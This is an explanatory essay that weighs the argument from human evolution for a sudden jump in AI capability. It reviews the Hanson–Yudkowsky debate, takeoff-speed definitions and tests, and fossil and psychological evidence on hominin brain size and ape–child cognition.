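# What human evolution implies about a sudden jump in AI capability

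## The argument and the terms it uses

Human evolution is one of the most cited precedents in the debate about how suddenly artificial intelligence (AI) will become powerful. The lineages of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times larger than chimpanzee brains, with much the same anatomy, and humans dominate the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, has cited this record since 2008 to argue that AI will also go abruptly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), reinterpreted the record in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that the rise of humans looks sudden because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that made them powerful, and he expects AI to progress more gradually.

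Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), describes how the answer affects planning for AI safety. If AI becomes powerful gradually, researchers can test systems slightly below human ability and governments have time to react, though no single actor will control the result. If it becomes powerful all at once, the safety methods have to exist beforehand, and nobody will have had a chance to try them on AI that powerful.

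### Takeoff, jumps and rates

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Writers on the subject agree on little else. Matthew Barnett compiled about a dozen rival definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had supposed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, classified takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries.

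Much of the confusion comes from running together a discontinuity, a rate change and change that is merely quick.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. For example, nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about as much as seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate would have. This estimate comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence for forecasting AI.

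A rate change happens when a trend becomes steeper, with or without a jump. Land speed records, taken as one linear series, contain no jump of more than ten years, yet shortly after the first jet-propelled car the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. If the same records are split into several shorter trends, jumps of 12 to 25 years appear, so the size of a jump depends heavily on how the trend is drawn. A jump and a rate change can also coincide. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set its airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of trend, and the annual gain in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

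An ability that has doubled every few months for years, and continues to do so, is changing fast without breaking its trend. Feedback makes this distinction harder to see. If better AI helps to build still better AI, progress may speed up enormously, even though each step is only a little faster than the one before. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability), AI Impacts does not call such a loop a discontinuity in the strict sense, but grants that it could look much like one to the people living through it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous.

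Anyone who cites human evolution as a precedent has to say what it is a precedent for. Seven million years is fast by evolutionary standards, but speed alone does not show that any trend broke.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts sizes a discontinuity by asking how early the progress arrived. The sum runs as follows:

size of jump = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier rate − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Separately, it calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point outside any plausible continuation of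 it, which it admits is a subjective judgement.

Choosing a trend is harder than calculating how far ahead of it a jump is. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century steamship, was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If they had been growing hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising, it was 11 or 13 years ahead. Barnett raises the same difficulty about economic history, where progress was much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the industrial revolution.

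Which quantity is measured matters just as much. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, but society is transformed when the IQ goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same. AI Impacts allows for this difference in its restatement of the argument from evolution, which it says suggests "discontinuous progress in returns, if not in intelligence itself".

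The measure doesn't work for a quantity that rises from zero, because the old rate of progress was zero and any jump equals infinitely many years of it. AI Impacts sets these cases aside as common and usually uninteresting (the first scooter of a given brand is one), and reasons that an important first step should also show up in some broader quantity that was already above zero. No other primate does mathematics or builds spaceships, so a count of spaceships can't measure the size of the human jump, but population, geographic range or energy use might.

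### Christiano's output test

Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

By Alexander's figure, world output now takes about 25 years to double, which is just under 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The test is therefore whether the world has a period of roughly 19 per cent growth on its way from 3 to 100 per cent. The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any growing economy would pass, since a year in which output doubles falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

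A claim about order underlies the numbers. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world before very powerful AI exists, though possibly only a few years before. In a fast takeoff, powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has transformed the world. The word "slow" is misleading. A takeoff that takes a few years would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's continuous scenario as much faster than any mainstream view. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a slow takeoff may even finish sooner, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of only near the end. He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", but the older terms are still more familiar.

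Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the test to historical estimates of gross world product to look for takeoffs faster than a slow one. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming, with no earlier recorded doubling in as few as 24,000 years. The industrial revolution was not one of the cases. The data are weak because the earliest records are, by Kokotajlo's description, fairly sparse, most of the figures come from one economist's reconstruction, and a note from May 2020 marks a source spreadsheet as "temporarily wrong".

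The test also has gaps. Barnett points out that world output might never double in a single year. He calls this "no takeoff", and it is neither fast nor slow in any useful sense. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that gradual progress in AI can also fail the test, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to have a noticeable effect on total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output and quadruples every year, while the other 99 per cent stands still. If output today is 100, the next four years bring it to 103, 115, 163 and 355. Output more than doubles between the third year and the fourth, and that doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished. Under Christiano's test this would be a fast takeoff, although the AI part of the economy grew at the same rate throughout.

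### The hominin record

A hominin is any species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, including *Australopithecus* and *Homo*. The table gives the main steps in round figures. The date of the split comes from Alexander, and the date of farming comes from Kokotajlo. The others are textbook dates, which new finds sometimes change. The last column is calculated from a total of seven million years.

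| Step | Approximate date | Share of the time since the split already past |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 7 million years ago | 0% |
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 million years ago | 40% |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million years ago | 73% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 96% |
| Farming | 9000 BC | 99.8% |
| Industry | AD 1760 onwards | 99.996% |

People who speak of "the human jump" may mean different events. The appearance of *Homo sapiens* was a biological event. Farming and industry came hundreds of thousands of years later, and most of what makes humans look overwhelming today (cities, machines, billions of people) came with them. Intermediate creatures also existed for most of the period. Alexander thinks that *Homo erectus* probably had language, though not mathematics, and it spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. A comparison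 of living humans with living chimpanzees omits both these intermediate creatures and the long delay before farming and industry.

### The five premises

Nobody in the debate states the argument in quite this form, but inferring a sudden jump in AI capability from human evolution requires each of the following claims.

1. Something about humans jumped. Yudkowsky treats the jump as plain fact, while AI Impacts finds it unclear that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominins at what evolution was optimising for, the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially.

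2. A small change in minds caused it. Yudkowsky relies on this when he argues that brains selected for chipping handaxes proved general enough to build nuclear plants, whereas AI Impacts suspects that human success may owe more to groups, through innovations such as language, than to superior individual intelligence.

3. The cause would repeat with further gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky expects minds above the human level to pull away in their turn, and AI Impacts notes on the other side that humans reached their own level without moving on at once to anything far superior.

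4. AI development will pass through a similar change, quickly. Yudkowsky affirms this and Christiano denies it, on the ground that AI developers work directly on usefulness and evolution did not.

5. One case is enough to learn this from. Yudkowsky returns to the case often, while Alexander came away from the exchange with Christiano thinking that it deserves little evidential weight, and AI Impacts went looking for other cases in the history of technology.

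The argument can still support a weaker conclusion if one of its premises is rejected. Suppose the human jump was real and AI will go through something like it, but the cause produces no further gains beyond the human level. AI could then leap to roughly human ability and improve slowly from there, which would be a serious discontinuity but not an "overwhelming" one. Or suppose the whole account of the past is right, but a single instance provides little information. A forecaster would then have reason to take a sudden jump somewhat more seriously, but not to expect one.

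The argument also comes in two versions, which AI Impacts lists separately. In the broader version, the returns to evolution rose suddenly somewhere near the human level, for an unspecified reason, so the returns to AI research may do the same. In the narrower version, brain size is the main difference between humans and their relatives, so AI systems running on more hardware should become disproportionately better. This version makes a sharper prediction but needs more evidence, since it fails if the difference lay in how human brains are organised or in what humans pass on to each other.

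Both versions differ from the argument from self-improvement, which holds that AI will speed up its own development once it is good enough at AI research. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* treats such an intelligence explosion and a discontinuity without self-improvement as separate questions. Yudkowsky believes in both, and when Christiano pressed him on chimpanzees, he resorted to self-improvement. A reader could therefore drop the evolutionary argument and still expect a fast takeoff.

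## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects them ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively). They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact, and that the rise of humans was one of a few sharp breaks in the history of life.

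Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite forecasts from this shared record. Hanson expected the whole world economy to start growing far faster, while Yudkowsky expected a single AI to leave everyone else behind. Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 per cent.

### Hanson's growth modes

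Hanson had worked out his view of history ten years earlier in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), where he looked for the curve that best describes total human output over two million years. Most of his figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from population because nearly everyone then lived close to subsistence. The data fitted a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which Hanson calls growth modes, each far faster than the one before. The table gives the values from the model he preferred; the last column is calculated from the doubling times.

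| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The odd date for industry comes from how the model joins one mode to the next. If the old mode produces x and the new mode produces y, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). A large value of a makes the faster mode take over abruptly, and a value near zero makes the change very gradual. The estimate of a was 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It was 0.094 for the transition to industry, so in the model industry's contribution overtakes the older economy's only in 2020, although growth had been speeding up for centuries.

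Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past factors gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. This range is misleadingly narrow, because a simpler model that just adds the modes together fits almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7) but gives a range of 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had given a range of one month to four years, and in the abstract of a revision dated December 2000 Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

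By 2008 Hanson had settled on a forecast that the economy would double in a week to a month after the next speed-up. His post *Outside View of Singularity* lists four breaks in the history of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He gave the same forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which puts the current doubling time at 15 years and past speed-ups at 60 to 250 times. Those figures imply a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the six-year doubling time in the growth paper.

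Hanson was forecasting faster growth across the whole economy, and he argued that no innovation confined to one sector could cause it. Manufacturing was under 10 per cent of American output, so making it almost free would not transform the economy. But wages were about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything. Hanson's favoured candidate was the emulation, a computer model of a particular scanned human brain. Emulations could speed up growth without being cleverer than people, because factories could produce them much faster than families can raise human workers.

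The record is thinnest for human evolution. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The genetic evidence he cited did not rule out steady exponential growth between two million years ago and the start of farming, but it did not show that such growth happened. For the growth mode before that, he tracked the size of the largest animal brains, which is not a measure of output.

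Others see no steady growth modes even in the better-documented period. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since AD 0, which took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, so growth accelerated more or less continuously until the twentieth century. Hanson had tried a curve of this kind, but it fit much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent, and implied infinite output in 2004. It is doubtful how much such comparisons can show. A later comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* describes the data as so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to informal argument.

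### Yudkowsky's change in the optimiser

Yudkowsky focused on what produces new designs rather than on how much those designs produce. He called natural selection and human thought optimisers, meaning processes that find rare, effective arrangements among a vast number of useless ones. Before humans, nearly all new designs on Earth came from natural selection. A cat learns during its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies, and a beaver can't work out how to build a beehive. Humans could invent almost anything and pass their inventions on, so new designs no longer had to evolve.

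Yudkowsky dramatised the point in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans and have never seen intelligence. The Skeptic extrapolates from evolution, which takes millions of years to make a complex adaptation, and supposes that brains might be 50 per cent faster. Since chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with humans, the Skeptic also expects them to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer guesses that brains will be a thousand times faster than evolution and that chimpanzees will be left out of the trade. The Believer is right but cannot explain why, and even his wildest guesses about what brains will build fall far short.

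The dialogue shows that careful extrapolation can miss an enormous break. It is limited evidence about AI because Yudkowsky wrote it knowing the outcome. He conceded elsewhere in the debate that without hindsight he might not have foreseen what the first self-copying molecule would lead to. Hanson is also a poor match for the Skeptic, since he too expected a break.

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky separated three influences on how fast an optimiser makes progress:

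- how good the designs are that lie within easy reach;
- the resources available for the search, such as the size of a breeding population;
- how efficiently the optimiser turns those resources into searching.

Most innovations in the history of life affected only the first two. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception because it changed how evolution itself searched. Yudkowsky thought AI would go further. Humans have developed all their science with brains much like those of the first farmers, but an AI that understood its own code could redesign itself, and the improved version could do so again.

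Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how such feedback can turn a small change into a large one. The reaction depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. It would have died away at 0.9994, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi's reactor reached, it doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky admitted that AI would not progress as smoothly, because a programmer has to find a new improvement each time.

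Human evolution is an imperfect precedent for self-improving AI. Human intelligence, the newer optimiser, outpaced natural selection, but early humans did not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky accepted this. He was willing to compare self-improving AI only with the origin of life, and only in the size of the change.

### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson used the outside view, in which a forecaster relies on the statistics of similar past cases and sets aside the details of the present one. Forecasters who take the inside view work through those details, and they tend to forget how quickly their errors accumulate. Hanson expected to hear "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception.

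Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works only while the underlying causes stay the same. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power over several decades. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, kept that trend going. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, a forecaster could infer little about the new rate from the old one. Yudkowsky later invoked a similar objection from economics by name, the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past economic data may disappear once a government bases its policy on it, because the pattern came from people's behaviour, which changes in response to the policy.

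The critique can show that a forecast is unreliable, but it doesn't provide a new one. Someone who knows that the causes of a trend are about to change still doesn't know how large the effect will be. Yudkowsky accepted this limit and claimed only "loose, qualitative conclusions", such as that progress should speed up.

Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's choice of cases. He thought that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category came close to assuming the conclusion. He imagined two possible next innovations, a superintelligent AI and a series of drugs that each add five IQ points, and found it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time for both. Hanson denied making that prediction. He said his estimate covered all the innovations that might come next, and he agreed that their effects might differ.

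Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had adopted or tested. Thousands of researchers had spent decades applying growth economics to many different events. Hanson thought that every forecast leaves out most features of its subject and should be judged by whether it keeps the useful ones. Which features are useful depends on the purpose, so someone who has to carry a hammer cares about its weight, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall cares about its colour.

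Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's account against history. If the largest accelerations come from changes in the optimiser, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases were similar in size. Hanson also did not believe that writing, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a change in how people think, had caused farming, since few farmers could write.

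Yudkowsky replied in *Life's Story Continues* that an innovation can be huge without changing the optimiser, if it brings enough new designs within reach. He later suggested that farming had led to writing rather than the reverse. This answers Hanson's objection, but if innovations can cause big accelerations whether or not they change the optimiser, the size of an acceleration is only weak evidence for the theory.

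Hanson was only moderately confident in his curve. When Yudkowsky asked, he put the probability that the series would break down at between a quarter and a half. He was far more confident that no single AI would take over, and he based this belief on a causal argument about how innovations spread.

### Whether one lineage or project pulls ahead

Hanson attributed human success largely to shared knowledge. He said in 2008 that he did not know enough about the first humans to judge what had set them apart. But he thought farming became possible once people had collectively learned enough about managing plants and animals, and that industry probably grew out of networks of specialists who exchanged what they knew.

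In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, he used this idea to explain why humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. When human ancestors evolved an improvement to the brain, chimpanzees could not acquire it, because useful genes rarely cross between species. The improvement could spread only if humans spread. An idea can reach other people through imitation and conversation, so its inventors keep less of the advantage.

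*Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons why the first to adopt a new growth mode seem to have gained less each time. First, information now spreads more easily. Second, competitors depend on one another more, which is why Britain, where industry began, gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more on other regions. Third, fewer generations fit into one doubling of the economy, so one group has less time to outbreed another. At 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting era and 36 in the farming era, and now takes less than one. Hanson noted that this third reason depends on how long a generation lasts. AI systems that could copy themselves in an hour would reverse it.

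Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team foresaw much of modern computing, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson, who sees minds as collections of many tools too, concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community.

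Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI astonishing. He argued that a rival can copy a mouse, but a person can't install a better cortex or faster neurons, so improvements to an AI's mind would be as useless to humans as human brain genes were to chimpanzees. Hanson asked why the improvements would not spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that AI projects with different values would be less willing to share than Engelbart had been with his fellow scientists. He also pointed out that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only the service.

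AI advances can spread in both ways. A published training method spreads like any other idea. A trained system is a computer file, and a rival with enough hardware could use a copy at once, so there is no barrier like the one between species, which would have kept chimpanzees from receiving human genes even if humans had wanted to share them. The owner can still keep the file on private servers, and a reader who replied to Hanson's post thought this would make AI much harder to reverse-engineer than farming or industrial machinery. The spread of AI therefore depends on secrecy, law and the cost of hardware, all of which people can change.

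A secret gives more protection the faster its owner is growing. Suppose rivals need six months to copy an innovation. In that time, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 2 per cent, while a project that doubles its output every month grows by a factor of 64. In his argument about generations, Hanson avoids this result by assuming that the time needed to catch up shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. It has shrunk before, since the change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few hundred. But if growth were as fast as he forecast, his conclusion would hold only if rivals could catch up within weeks.

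## Whether brain size and cognition show a jump

A fossil skull preserves the approximate volume of the brain it held, so the record of early human brain size is much fuller than the two population estimates Hanson had. This makes brain size the easiest biological measure to use in testing the argument's first premise, that something about humans jumped.

### Skull volumes since the split

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives average skull volumes for about twenty hominin species. The table shows the main ones. The dates for *Homo* are rounded textbook ranges, and the last column divides each volume by the chimpanzee average of 405 ml.

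| Species | Years ago | Average volume (ml) | Skulls | Multiple of chimpanzee average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 | 0.9 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 | 1 | 0.8 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 | 1.1 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.7 million | 609 | 6 | 1.5 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9–1.4 million | 825 | 4 | 2.0 |
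| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.6–0.1 million | 959 | 15 | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 300,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | – | 1,330 | over 500 | 3.3 |

These species do not form a single line of descent, and some later hominins had small brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 510 ml. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 years ago and had a brain of 426 ml.

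The brains of living people are 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, not four times, as is often said. The fourfold figure is correct only for the whole increase from *Sahelanthropus* to the people of the Ice Age. Brain size has since fallen by about 11 per cent, from 1,499 to 1,330 ml, so brains were not growing during the period in which humans took up farming and industry.

Body size also matters, since larger primates generally have larger brains. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, estimated that an ordinary primate of human weight would have a brain of 438 ml. Their human average of 1,478 ml is 238 per cent above that, or 3.4 times as large. That average comes from fossil skulls, and using the living average of 1,330 ml would give 3.0 times. An earlier analysis had estimated that human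 brains were only 10 per cent larger than expected. Miller and colleagues object that it ignored how closely the species were related and included humans in the data used to predict human brain size, which pulls the prediction towards the actual human value.

### One doubling in 1.7 million years

Hominin brains grew from roughly 450 ml about 3 million years ago to roughly 1,350 ml about 300,000 years ago. They tripled in size, or doubled about 1.6 times, in 2.7 million years, so one doubling took about 1.7 million years.

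A much larger sample gives the same result. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls covering the last 3.2 million years. The line he fitted rises by 0.416 natural-log units per million years. A doubling is 0.693 units, so brain size takes 1.7 million years to double at that rate.

Hanson's doubling time for earlier animal brains, 34 million years, is 20 times longer. But that figure is an average over more than 500 million years, so it would not show a burst of growth in a single lineage, and other lineages may have had bursts as fast as the human one. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier reconstruction of primate evolution in which the human brain's absolute growth was exceptional, but its rate of growth relative to body size was not.

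The first half of the hominin record is a closer comparison. Brains grew from about 365 ml in *Sahelanthropus* 7 million years ago to 446 ml in *Australopithecus afarensis* about 3.5 million years ago, a rate of one doubling every 12 million years. At that rate, growing to 1,350 ml would have taken another 19 million years, but it took 3.2 million. By the measure AI Impacts uses for technology, the human brain ended up about 16 million years ahead of its earlier trend.

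The lead built up over three million years, through species with brains of 600, 800 and 1,200 ml. The table therefore suggests a change in rate rather than the huge discontinuity that a single step would have been.

Even the change in rate is uncertain when estimated from the oldest skulls. If the baseline starts with the one measured skull of *Ardipithecus* (about 325 ml, 4.4 million years ago), the early rate becomes one doubling in 2 million years, and growth hardly sped up afterwards. The past 3.2 million years provide better evidence because there are enough skulls from that period to fit statistical models.

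### A slope, a step or several bursts

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tested directly for a jump. They grouped 94 fossils from between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago into periods of 200,000 years and compared six descriptions of the resulting brain-size curve. The three simple ones were a steady trend, a random walk (in which increases and decreases are equally likely) and stasis (variation around a fixed average). The other three began with stasis and then switched once, either to a trend, to a random walk or to stasis at a new level, which is what a jump would look like.

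The steady trend fitted best by far. It accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between periods, and the result held when Du and colleagues changed the length of the periods or removed ten damaged skulls.

Gingerich found a more uneven pattern. He grouped his skulls into periods of 100,000 years, smoothed the averages slightly, and tested every stretch of the series to see whether it changed more or less than a random walk would. Four phases emerged:

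- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago;
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million;
- little change again from 1.5 million to 700,000;
- growth from 700,000 to about 10,000.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues compared six models, none of which allowed more than one switch, so they did not test a curve that stopped and started twice. Gingerich stresses that grouping and smoothing affect which pattern appears, and the boundaries between his phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. Tattersall and colleagues also describe the growth in brain size as "extremely episodic and irregular". But Gingerich's bursts lasted 500,000 and 700,000 years, and neither took hominins from an ape-sized brain to a human one.

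The newest study, Hubbe and Harvati's *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (2026), also casts doubt on the steady trend. It measured the shape and size of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls, sorted them into eight groups, and again compared six models. For the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk received 96 per cent of the statistical support on the main measure of braincase shape, and stasis received 84 per cent on overall size. A gradual trend driven by selection received under 4 per cent on both.

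A model of stasis could fit best even though the braincase plainly grew from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, because the method penalises complex models and the *Homo sapiens* lineage supplied only six groups to outweigh that penalty. Hubbe and Harvati accept that they may have too few groups to detect bursts. Removing the earliest group from the Neanderthal lineage made models with a burst, or with a pull towards some best value, fit better. Their study is a reason to doubt that selection pushed steadily for larger brains, but it is not evidence of a jump, since a random walk also proceeds by small steps.

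Brain size could also have jumped when new species formed, which is roughly what Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge thought. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, they saw no gradual change within any hominin species and thought the average rose because larger-brained species did better than smaller-brained ones. If they were right, the smooth average would hide a few discrete steps.

Du and colleagues divided the total growth into change within lineages, the appearance of new ones and the disappearance of old ones. Growth within lineages made up 88 per cent of the total if they recognised few species and 64 per cent if they recognised many. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test so far in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They assembled 285 skulls from the whole seven million years and separated the average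 brain size of each species from each skull's difference from that average. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates and disputed species.

Within species, later skulls had larger brains. With body size included in the model, there was no separate trend over time from one species to the next, and the number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls lacked a body weight, so Püschel and colleagues drew one for each at random from the range known for its species. Filling the gaps by a different method did not change the result.

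There is also fairly good evidence that brain growth sped up. In the models of Püschel and colleagues, brains grew faster within later species than within earlier ones, and fastest among Neanderthals. Miller and colleagues compared four models of how hominin brain sizes, relative to the size expected for their body weight, changed after the split from chimpanzees. The best model combined an upward trend with acceleration. It was clearly better than a constant-speed trend but only slightly better than acceleration without a trend, and the test used just nine species. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, dates the change to about 2.5 million years ago, when *Homo* appeared. Before then, hominin brain sizes followed a line that also fits many other primates, and afterwards they rose much more steeply.

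None of this growth was too fast for ordinary natural selection. Du and colleagues calculated from studies of living populations that steady selection of typical strength would enlarge hominin brains by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years. Doubling every 1.7 million years enlarges them by a factor of only 1.13 in the same time. Growth within lineages stayed below the expected rate in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, which suggests that selection was intermittent.

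The fossils cannot rule out brief spurts of growth. Their dates are typically uncertain by about 100,000 years, or some 4,000 generations, so a change that took a tenth of that time would look gradual. The record does rule out a single leap across most of the gap in size between an ape's brain and a human's. For brain size, then, the first premise holds only if it means that the rate of growth changed. Its defenders can still argue that volume is the wrong measure, and that a modest increase in size produced a sudden increase in ability. Whether each addition of volume brought a larger gain in ability than the last is a separate question, but psychologists have tried to measure the difference in ability between apes and humans directly.

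### Tests on apes and children

In the best-known attempt, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten of the 16 tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under one of several moving cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as following another's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find a reward, or copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube.

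On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about two-thirds of the time, with orangutans somewhat behind. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and both ape species about a third. The children did only about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks even though a child of that age already has roughly four-fifths of its adult brain volume, more than twice a chimpanzee's. If the human advantage were higher general intelligence from early childhood, the children should have done better on both sets of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people. This cultural explanation would make the human case less like AI.

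Age is the most obvious problem with this comparison. Many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults, while the children were toddlers. Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes*, therefore compared 48 children and 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all between two and four years old. At two, the children and apes again did about equally well on the physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead because the apes had hardly improved. On the social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and their lead had widened by four. So the near-tie on the physical tasks reflects a stage of development and does not measure how far adult humans differ from adult apes. The study also does not show what causes the later gap, since the children had spent two more years talking with adults as well as growing.

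Critics also doubted that the social tests were fair. In a 2008 letter to *Science*, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, Frans de Waal and colleagues pointed out that the children were dealing with their own species, with a parent close by, while the apes had to read the gestures of a different species. This could lower the apes' social scores in particular, because the experimenter's species matters little when the task is to find a hidden reward.

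Upbringing also differed, since the children had grown up among people and the apes had mostly grown up in sanctuaries. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011), in *The role of socio-communicative rearing environments in the development of social and physical cognition in apes*, tested a small group of apes raised by people who constantly communicated with them. They outperformed apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially on communication, and scored close to previously published results for children of two and a half. Rearing therefore probably explains some of the social gap in the 2007 study, though the sample was too small to show how much. Being raised by people did not give the apes the abilities of human adults.

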